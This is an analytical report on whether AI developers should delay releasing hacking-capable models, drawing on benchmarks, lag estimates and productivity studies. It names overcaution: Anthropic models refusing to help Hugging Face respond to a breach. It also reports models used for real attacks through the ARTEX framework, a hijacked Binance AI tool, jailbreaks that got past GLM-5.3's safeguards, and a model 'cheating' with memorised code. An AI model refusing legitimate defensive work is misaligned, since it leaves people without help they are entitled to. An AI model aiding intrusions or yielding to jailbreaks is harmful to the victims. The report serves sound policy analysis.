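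Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company deliberately trained it to find flaws by having it practise on cyber tasks. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks, citing the model's hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* records that the company then released them under an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model.

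When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in September, the model built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, either total would typically vary by about seven between runs by chance, so this test can't show which model is better. Both rates look low compared with the benchmark's own results, where Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 of 41 flaws with three attempts at each. Anthropic presumably ran the test under different conditions.

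The two models differ much more in their safeguards. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work, according to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

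CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks. It put the model about four months behind leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

GLM-5.3 did less well in Irregular's tests, completing 3 of 13 long attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can recognize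 a planted flaw as a change, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that has been in the code for years, like the one in Unbox.

Memory can't explain everything GLM-5.3 did. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used it to attack six recent versions of Firefox in a controlled test, and it succeeded against all of them. Against the most recent versions, the model combined an unpublished flaw with one that Mozilla had fixed in its code but not yet in a released version. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers spent over $100,000 on the whole Firefox experiment. They spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed.

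GLM-5.3 thus seems to be close to Mythos Preview at building an exploit but well behind the best closed models at carrying out a whole attack. AISI likewise found that GLM-5.2's lag was longer on networks than on short tasks. Someone with GLM-5.3 could probably use the Unbox patch to work out how to break into the hospital's mail server, but would be less likely to get from there to the patient records.

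Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and lawmakers think open-weight models are dangerous. But a near tie with Mythos Preview makes Anthropic's own model look less exceptional. Other testers confirm that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking, though they put it further behind Mythos Preview than Anthropic's headline figures do. On Epoch AI's index it is five points below Mythos Preview, which is more than the three points between it and GPT-5.4.

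### Closed rivals and cheaper tools

OpenAI caught up with Anthropic much sooner than Z.ai did. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and scored only three points lower on Epoch AI's index. On 23 June, two weeks after Fable 5's launch, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that a specialized version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. On Epoch AI's trend, leading models would not have reached even Mythos Preview's level for about another five months. A developer that used the trend to plan a delay would have greatly overestimated its lead.

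The closed models then moved further ahead, with Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 both scoring 171 on the index by October. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route in. Both Astra models took it over in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. So an open-weight model that had caught up with Mythos Preview was still far behind the models that developers were by then deciding whether to release.

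Some researchers thought attackers did not need to wait for any of these models. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws as Mythos without such models, and that AISLE claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests. Fort's experiments with small models support the claim about finding flaws, but not a similar claim about building exploits. If the claim about finding flaws is right, the lag for finding them was close to zero before Anthropic withheld anything, and the lag of several months applies mainly to exploits and complete attacks.

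Claims that a rival has caught up can also be premature. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as rivalling Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at working on its own, for roughly half the cost. Within weeks, AISI and CAISI both found that it was closer in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, a model from February. A developer that believed the June description might have ended a delay several months too early.

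### What Anthropic and OpenAI gave up

In October, Amodei wrote of the Mythos delay, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Constantin. He was answering criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large.

The dates partly support him. Anthropic's lead in hacking lasted at most 77 days, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the report that GPT-5.5-Cyber had overtaken Mythos 5. The public had no Mythos-class model for the first 63 of those days. But most customers buy a model for programming or office work, and a rival that is ahead in hacking may not be ahead in those.

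Anthropic gave up less of its lead in research, because it could keep using its own models to develop the next ones. According to Mantell and Stewart, Opus 5.5 tied with Astra for first place in October on both Epoch AI's index of general ability and its cyber index, so the delay evidently did not leave Anthropic behind for long. A developer that delays training or internal use risks more, because its researchers also have to wait.

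OpenAI wrote in August that stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It was describing its move to safer research systems, which it would have needed even if it had not held back Astra. A significant number of research jobs were still on hold on 18 August because OpenAI had not finished moving them.

Neither statement includes a figure for lost revenue. The clearest published amounts are the credits and cash that Anthropic promised to defenders, worth at most $104 million in total. The computing that the credits buy presumably costs Anthropic less than their face value. But a developer could withhold a model without spending anything on helping defenders.

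The developer gives up the difference between what customers would spend with the new model on sale and what they spend without it. Anthropic kept selling other models throughout the delay, including the new Opus 4.7, and many customers who would have bought the stronger model probably bought one of these instead.

Some of the remaining sales are only postponed. A company that wants a model to rewrite an old accounting program can do it in June instead of April, and the developer gets the same money two months later. But a company whose programmers use a model every day will use an older model or a rival's during the delay, and the developer permanently loses any extra revenue the new model would have earned in those months.

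Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a month and a new model would raise this to $2.4 billion. A two-month delay puts $0.8 billion of sales at risk. If a quarter of that comes from work that can wait, the developer earns $0.2 billion later and loses $0.6 billion. Suppose the delay also drives away customers who spend $50 million a month, and they stay with a rival for a year after the launch. That costs the developer another $0.6 billion, as much as the sales it lost during the delay.

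These numbers are invented, but they show why a close rival makes a delay more expensive for the developer. Customers are more likely to wait if they have no good substitute, but Anthropic's customers could switch to GPT-5.5, which went on sale in April.

### Publicity and scarce computing power

A developer might have other reasons to restrict a model. Calling it too dangerous to release is good advertising, and critics accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-2. Restricting access may also be the easiest way to launch a model when the company lacks the computing power to offer it to everyone.

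The publicity explanation is more convincing if the danger was exaggerated. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thought Anthropic had presented Mythos as a new class of cyber weapon. Earlier in October he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. He expected more security incidents but no sudden leap in harm. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month by then, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. By the end of October he still mostly held this view but was nervous about it.

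Even if Lambert was right about the danger, Anthropic might have believed its own warnings. Independent tests show that Mythos Preview was unusually good at building exploits, though they can't show the company's motives. A company can also get publicity by not restricting access. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos's restricted access and argued that a few closed-model companies should not control advanced defensive tools.

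A shortage of computing power is plausible too. The average ExploitBench attempt cost nearly seven times as much with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.7, so serving the larger model to everyone might have required much more hardware. If Anthropic had no spare capacity, sales of Mythos would have displaced sales of its other models, and the delay would have cost it little revenue.

But a shortage of computing power doesn't explain how Anthropic restricted the model. A company short of computing power can raise its prices or limit each customer's use. It doesn't need to forbid a bank from using the model to write reports, as the terms for Mythos Preview did. Anthropic also moved staff from other teams to work on safeguards. OpenAI added monitoring that used more computing power, which would be an odd choice if its real problem was a lack of chips.

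Both companies may still have had mixed motives. If a shortage meant they gave up little by delaying, the delays are weaker evidence of what they would do with a dangerous model that was cheap to run and in great demand.

### If others will release it anyway

Delaying a model does not stop attackers who can use a comparable one elsewhere. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, attackers had to wait a little under five months for GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic used the first 63 days to work on its safeguards, and for the remaining 80 or so, those safeguards protected people from a capability that attackers could not yet download. Waiting until September would have added little protection against exploit building.

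With the invented values from the earlier cost-benefit model, a two-month delay breaks even when attackers are about 3.7 months behind. The delay would gain $1 billion at AISI's estimate of seven months and $0.1 billion at its estimate of four, though slightly higher losses to users would turn the smaller gain into a loss. The usual argument that rivals will release something similar is therefore a good reason to keep a delay short, but the measured lags are long enough to allow one of a month or two.

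A developer also uses up part of its lead before it announces anything. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February, about six months before GLM-5.3's weights were released, and at least five weeks of that lead had passed when it announced Mythos Preview. Defenders would benefit more if their head start began as soon as the developer recognized what its model could do.

Withholding a model may also slow rivals down, because they can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. The White House argued in an April memorandum that models trained this way don't match the originals' full performance. Lebovic (2026) disagreed in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, citing the cyber skills of the earlier GLM-5.1. If Lebovic is right, a public release could help a rival catch up, and delaying the release would delay the rival too.

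This probably had little effect on GLM-5.3's hacking ability. When Z.ai announced the model, Fable 5 had been back on sale for only about six weeks, and its classifiers diverted flagged hacking requests. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 learned by practising. Rivals could also train on the answers of other strong models that were already public.

Rivals sometimes delay releasing their models too. Z.ai announced its two-week wait a week after OpenAI said it was holding back Astra. Two weeks is short, and nobody has shown that one decision led to the other, but a developer can no longer safely assume that its rivals will never wait.

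If a careful company falls behind, less careful ones may have more influence over how AI develops. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its commitment to pause training. The argument is stronger against a long pause in training than against a delayed release, since the company can continue its research while it holds back the finished model. A delay of several months could still matter if lost sales left the company with less money for computing power.

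A developer that regularly reviews its delay should be ready for its lead to shrink suddenly. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 had produced no complete exploits, and about five weeks later anyone could download GLM-5.3.

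## What defenders and other users lose while they wait

The earlier cost-benefit model gave users' losses an invented value of $0.8 billion for each month of delay. The real figure depends on how much better the withheld model is than the best one people can already buy. Suppose a programmer finishes 20 tasks a month alone, 30 with the best model on sale and 31 with the withheld one. The programmer can keep using the older model during a two-month delay, so the delay means two fewer finished tasks, rather than the 22 that would be lost with no AI at all.

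The gap between a delayed model and the best one on sale can also shrink during the delay. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, its best model on sale was Opus 4.6. It released Opus 4.7 nine days later and Opus 4.8 on 28 May, so by June its customers had less to gain from Fable 5.

### Programmers with no security role

Most productivity studies compare programmers who use AI with programmers who don't, so they greatly overstate what users lose from a delay. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Adopting every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects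 a developer worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

Coding activity overstates value because writing code is only one step in making software. Suppose a team spends ten hours writing a feature and ten hours reviewing, testing and releasing it. If a model lets the team write the code ten times as fast, the feature takes 11 hours instead of 20, so the team can ship 82% more features. Even instant writing would only double its output. People also may not want what the team ships. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four.

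*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project has accepted). Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly number per active developer rose from 21 to 44. The paper's main estimate, which allows for changes that affected the whole company, is that AI increased output by 46%. The typical pull request also grew, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the company didn't limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues think other companies would probably gain less.

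Neither study measured the benefit of replacing a good model with a better one. Three new Claude models came out while He and colleagues were collecting data, but the researchers couldn't separate the models' effects from the effect of developers using AI more. Demirer and colleagues did find that early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made many more commits once Opus 4.5 came out, which suggests that better models at least raise activity.

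The US government's suspension of Fable 5 in June provided a more direct test. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who used Fable 5 during its three days on sale with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. Fable 5 scored 10.8 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software. When the 297 developers had access to Fable 5, the share of their pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 points higher (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

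This share had little room to rise, because the same developers already had 93% of their pull requests merged before Fable 5 came out. The number of merged pull requests has no such ceiling. Across six other Claude upgrades in 2026, developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4% more per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. During a delay, programmers might therefore produce as much as they would with the new model, or about a tenth less.

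The Fable 5 users were also slow to go back to the model. They credited it on 82% of their pull requests before the suspension, but on only 27% in the two weeks after access returned. This suggests they hadn't missed it badly, though its price or usage limits may have deterred some of them.

Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model can already do. If so, the people who lose most from a delay are the few with problems that only the new model can solve, and an average hides their losses. Merges also don't measure quality or time saved. In one sample, authors themselves merged 95% of the pull requests, so a merge shows only that the author was satisfied. Hua cites a study in which a year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. At that rate, two months of progress would save a little over 1%.

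### Whether a better model writes safer code

A delay could do lasting damage if programmers spend it using a weaker model that writes less secure code. Suppose they make 200 changes with the available model and 20 contain a security flaw, when only 16 would have with the withheld model. The four extra flaws could remain in the software for years after the better model is released. Anthropic predicted in April that models like Mythos Preview would help produce new software with far fewer security bugs.

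There is little evidence on whether this has happened. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites experts who warn that AI introduces new vulnerabilities in over 10% of its coding work. The figure means little without the rate for human programmers or an older model on similar tasks. In Hua's data, pull requests failed automated checks about as often after an upgrade as before it. But those checks mostly test whether the software works, and Unbox would pass such tests despite its missing length check, as long as every test file recorded its length correctly. The most relevant evidence is still the TOSSS test, in which models choose the secure one of two pieces of code. One model family steadily improved on it, but this task is much easier than writing a secure program.

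AI can also make software less secure by producing more code than people can check. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they wrote comments on fell from about 39% to 21%. The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes, but a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations and found that people other than the author reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few prolific AI users probably account for it.

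Delaying a new model could reduce the number of new flaws if the model mainly increases the amount of code, but delay increases that number if the model makes fewer mistakes per change. Nobody seems to have measured which effect was larger for Mythos Preview or Astra.

### What a stronger model adds to defence

The evidence that AI helps defenders is strongest for finding flaws, but even there the gain over older models varies greatly. Mozilla found more than ten times as many Firefox flaws with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6, while curl's maintainers, who had already used other AI tools, found one minor flaw with Mythos Preview. A defender who has never searched its code with AI can therefore gain a lot from a model already on sale. Defenders who have already searched their code with such models probably lose the most by waiting for a better one.

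Defenders also use AI to review code before it goes into a product. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it write review comments by itself. At a company studied by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The survey figures don't show how many security flaws AI review catches, and He and colleagues didn't measure that either.

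Security teams could also use AI for triage (deciding which alerts need attention first) and incident response (stopping an attack and repairing the damage). According to CSIS, AI can speed up monitoring and some repairs, but the strongest results come from pilots and controlled settings. CSIS does not compare a withheld model with one on sale, so any figure for what triage teams lose during a delay would be a guess.

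After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models to help it respond, but they refused (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). It used an open-weight Chinese model instead. Overcautious safeguards caused the refusals, and a delay could prevent some similar ones if the developer used the time to make its safeguards more precise. The case also shows that a defender without access to the best model may find a usable substitute, even in an emergency.

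### Who had to wait for Mythos

The companies in Project Glasswing lost little as defenders, because they had the strongest model available for finding flaws and gave up only its other uses. Many outsiders also benefited from their work. A clinic in Madrid that runs Windows gets the same patches as an American bank, whether or not anyone in Spain has used the model. Outsiders lost more where their security depended on software they had written themselves or on how they had set up their own networks.

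European banks write a lot of their own software, which helps explain why European officials wanted access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* reported that no government in the European Union (EU) had access when the euro area's finance ministers met on 4 May, almost four weeks after the model was announced. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had urged the EU to demand access. Carlos Cuerpo, Spain's economy minister, wanted European companies to have access so that they could protect themselves, according to The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026). The ministers also worried that European companies would fall behind American ones. After the meeting, Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, said he wanted European companies to be able to test their defences, according to The Star's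 *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws* (2026).

Anthropic was only partly responsible for keeping the group small. The White House opposed its plan to add 70 organizations, The Next Web reported. In early June, Anthropic expanded access to 150 organizations in 15 countries, including Australia (Santos Andrade, *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos AI access to Australia and 14 other countries*). On 1 June, eight days before Fable 5 went on public sale, the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) was about to become the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

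Parts of the US government waited even longer. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA got full access around 10 June and still had no clear guidance from the White House a week later. On the same day, GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) described an invitation to US states and other government agencies to join a defence programme limited to 100 members. The public launch had already happened, so these agencies could hardly have used the model to prepare for it.

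OpenAI's first group of defenders for Astra was smaller still. It included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI wouldn't name them, according to Forlini. Secrecy may protect these defenders from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether their own suppliers are in the group.

Countries without large technology companies were even less likely to be represented in these groups. The Modern Diplomacy opinion article *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argues that such countries need early warning and a way to take part in evaluating new models. Early warning would burden a developer much less than full access. A government could learn which kinds of system the model breaks into most easily without receiving the model itself.

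### What excluded defenders lose by waiting

Defenders without access don't lose a head start because of the delay, since releasing the model to everyone in April would have given it to attackers on the same day. Most attackers also lack the model during the delay, so many of the flaws that only it can find stay hidden from them as well as from these defenders.

The delay does harm defenders when attackers already know of a flaw, or can find it by other means, and the defender needs the withheld model to find it. Suppose the volunteers behind Unbox can't find the missing length check with any model on sale, but a criminal group noticed it last year. Each month of delay then gives the criminals another month to exploit it. Such cases exist. In the Qualys data, attackers were using half of the prominent flaws before anyone disclosed them. But RAND's figures on rediscovery suggest that such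 cases make up a small share of all flaws, unless AI has made independent discovery much more common.

Defenders without early access also fall behind those who have it. If a bank in New York can use the model to search its code for flaws in April and a bank in Madrid can't until June, the Madrid bank will be an easier target for criminals who get a comparable model in July. The Madrid bank is still better off than if everyone had got the model in April, provided it can fix its most serious flaws in the month before the criminals get theirs.

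### An estimate for two months

The table estimates what programmers and excluded defenders lose during a two-month delay. The number of programmers, the value of their work, the number of flaws and the damage per flaw are invented.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers who would switch to the new model | 2 million | 2 million |
| Value of one programmer's work per month | $10,000 | $10,000 |
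| Extra merged work with the new model | 2.4% | 10.2% |
| Share of that extra work that has value | 30% | 100% |
| **Programmers' loss** | **$0.29 billion** | **$4.08 billion** |
| Flaws that excluded defenders would have fixed sooner | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance that attackers exploit one in the meantime | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| Damage from each exploited flaw | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Excluded defenders' loss** | **$0.01 billion** | **$1.14 billion** |
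| **Total over two months** | **$0.30 billion** | **$5.22 billion** |

The 2.4% and 10.2% are Hua's central estimate and the top of the interval. The 30% comes from Demirer and colleagues, who found that coding agents working alongside a developer raised pull requests by about 65% but releases by only 20%, or about 30% as much. The low chance of exploitation is RAND's 90-day rediscovery rate scaled down to two months. The high chance is RAND's rate for a full year, which assumes that AI tools already on sale have made attackers six times as fast.

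The total loss from waiting is between $0.15 billion and $2.6 billion a month, a range that includes the earlier model's $0.8 billion. In that model, a two-month delay with attackers six months behind breaks even if the unprotected AI model would do $0.65 billion of harm a month. In the low case here, the extra fixes made during the delay would cover the delay's cost even if the AI model did no harm. In the high case, the harm would have to reach about $2.5 billion a month for the delay to break even.

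For programmers, the low case is probably closer to the truth. The high case uses the top of a wide interval and assumes that every extra merged change is as valuable as the programmer's usual work. Even the low case, a gain of $72 a month per programmer, could be too high, since Hua's interval includes zero. At the company He and colleagues studied, the monthly bill for Claude Code reached $856 per developer. A new model that raised that bill by 10% would cost more than the $72 gain, although part of the price is the AI developer's profit.

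But the estimate leaves out everyone who would use the model for something other than programming. If 20 million office workers and researchers each lost $20 a month, that would add $0.8 billion over two months, more than everything else in the low case. The estimate also leaves out rare but very valuable uses, such as contributing to a scientific result that the delay would postpone by two months. Before a delay, a developer could narrow the range by letting a few hundred customers try the model on ordinary work in a secure setting and comparing their output with that of similar customers who use the older model.

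### Wide access and faster attackers

After the government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized an open letter asking it to reverse the decision. The signers included security leaders at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. The letter said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)). It had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)).

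Anthropic and the letter's signers both said that other models could do what had alarmed the government. If so, defenders could have used those models instead, and they lost little for that task when Fable 5 disappeared. Their main losses must have been in other kinds of work, where Fable 5 was better than its rivals, and in access to Mythos 5, which vetted defenders also lost. Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. His argument is therefore a good one for releasing a model with safeguards and letting vetted defenders keep their access, but a weak one for giving everybody the unrestricted version.

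Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy restricts defenders but not attackers, and that defenders should assume their adversaries already have frontier models or earlier models that are almost as powerful. That assumption was probably too pessimistic about exploit building in June, more than two months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. His objection becomes stronger once attackers have a comparable open-weight model.

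The case against wide access is that attackers can use a new model sooner than many defenders can. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies in the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could speed up both attack and defence. The two sides may not speed up at the same rate. An attacker needs only one working exploit and can start on the day of the release, while a hospital needs a budget, someone who understands the results, and a night when it can restart its servers. CSIS sees a significant risk that defenders using older procedures will not keep up with attackers during the transition. It expects small firms, open-source projects and local utilities to lag because they lack money, urgency or expertise.

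Some of these organizations can't afford even ordinary protection. *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* (Geller, 2026) describes DEF CON Franklin, a project that was seeking charitable grants to pay for such protection. Its founder said the federal government would eventually have to step in. Access to Mythos Preview would do little for a water system that has nobody to run the model, while an attacker with the same model could endanger that system immediately.

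The benefit of wide access thus depends on who gets it. Software makers and security companies can use a strong model quickly, and each one protects many customers. One company that monitors 500 small water systems can do more with the model than 500 water operators who each have an account. Cloud providers also protect many customers at once, and CSIS notes that small firms that move their data to cloud servers can expect the same standard of protection as large corporations.

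These differences are a reason for giving vetted suppliers access early and expanding the group quickly, while the public waits for safeguards. Project Glasswing roughly followed this plan, but it took about eight weeks to extend access to 150 organizations. Most of the newcomers had only about a week with the model before Fable 5 went on sale.

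## Attacks since comparable models became available

By early December 2026, attackers had been able to download GLM-5.3, a model close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, for a little over three months. AI-assisted attacks rose sharply during that time, but they mostly targeted familiar weaknesses, and nobody seems to have published data on how many needed such a strong model.

### What people expected

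Lambert collected predictions from the days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" if such abilities spread. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected the model to give attackers zero-day exploits for nearly all software, and wrote that the result would be chaos.

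If the predictions were right, attacks with new zero-days should become common once anyone can download a comparable model. Attackers might instead do what they did before, only faster and against more targets. This milder outcome would not prove the predictions wrong, because they were about Mythos Preview in April, and defenders had almost five more months to prepare for GLM-5.3.

### The rise in autumn 2026

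The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency largely blamed agentic frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers, who sell access to a developer's model without permission.

An agentic framework is software that uses a language model to pursue a goal. The operator names a target, and the framework splits the attack into steps, runs hacking tools and uses the results to choose the next step. Against the hospital with the forgotten mail server, it might try some leaked passwords, look for an unprotected backup, then recognize the old version of Unbox and run a known exploit. A skilled person could do all of this, but few would spend two days on one small hospital, while a framework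 can try a thousand overnight.

Attacks can become more harmful without becoming more inventive. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses involved were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attack frameworks worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect.

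ARTEX, the framework that attracted the most attention, came out in July as an open-source tool for security testing. According to a November FBI alert reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), people were using ARTEX maliciously by August. Criminals used it to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people in attacks on South Korean financial institutions.

Government hackers used it too. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes how a group aligned with the Chinese state exploited a breach at ConnectWise, a software supplier, and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organizations' cloud accounts. In several cases the group gained privileged access within three hours of first targeting an organization. Another China-based group used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in October and planted malware at nine. That is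 a success rate below 5%, but a low rate matters less when each attempt takes few resources.

People still directed these campaigns, choosing the targets and overseeing the work. In a separate set of ransomware attacks on an estimated 62 organizations, people approved the AI's actions, The Hacker News reported in *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026).

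On 5 December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that AI-assisted campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world since at least October. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. The FBI did not give the number of incidents in the warning. CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but it did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

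Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. But 16 days is a short period, and a break-in at one supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file reports.

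### Twice as many exploited flaws

By mid-November 2026, the world's flaw databases had recorded more than 100,000 new software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

If the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number exploited also doubles. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 700 flaws out of 50,000 and 1,400 out of 100,000. If AI had only added flaws that no attacker wanted, the number exploited would have stayed at 700 and the share would have fallen to 0.7%. Attackers therefore seem to have kept up with the growing number of flaws.

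This doesn't mean attacks doubled. Attackers might have spread the same number of break-ins over more flaws, or used a single flaw against thousands of victims. The share for 2026 will probably rise, because attackers often start using a flaw many months after it is published.

The count also leaves out much of what worried the NCSC. If a programmer leaves a company's access key on a public website, an agent can find it in minutes, but the mistake never enters a database of software flaws. On 3 November, British officials said they had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, they reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The count's omission of such mistakes may explain the difference.

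### The Binance theft

The largest incident of the autumn shows that the label "AI attack" can be misleading. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed North Korea.

Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

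If Segal is right, withholding a stronger model from the public would probably not have prevented the theft, because it would not have stopped the sham interviews or secured a tool that Binance was already running. Lambert also notes that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of hacks, so thefts from them are weak evidence that something has changed.

Any estimate of harm depends heavily on how people classify this one theft. The $6.3 billion is more than six times the invented monthly harm in the earlier cost-benefit model. Anyone who counted the theft as damage from a newly released hacking model could use it to justify almost any delay.

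### Other explanations for the rise

The rise began soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, but several other things happened at about the same time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | ARTEX comes out |
| August | Earliest known malicious use of ARTEX |
| Late August | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3's weights |
| 3 September | OpenAI starts releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| September | Start of the rise that the NCSC observed |

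On timing alone, Astra is as likely a cause as GLM-5.3, and ARTEX is slightly more likely, since attackers were using it by August. ARTEX needs a language model to run, and GLM-5.3 may have made it more dangerous. But the NCSC referred to cheap open models in general, and investigators can often recognize the framework more easily than the model behind it. For example, the FBI advises looking for "artex" in file names and in the labels that programs send to websites.

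Attackers may also have used older models. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that in July hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which took more expertise and computing power to run. Underground markets were selling access to jailbroken versions of leading models. Trying leaked passwords and known exploits does not require a model that can write new exploits, so many of the autumn's attacks might have been possible with a model from the spring.

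Attacks were increasing well before comparable models became available. The NCSC handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Newswav's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK in cyberspace, NCSC warns*. Before Mythos Preview existed, the agency had also forecast that by 2027 AI would make attacks more numerous and damaging, mainly by improving existing techniques, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. The attacks of autumn 2026 fit that forecast well.

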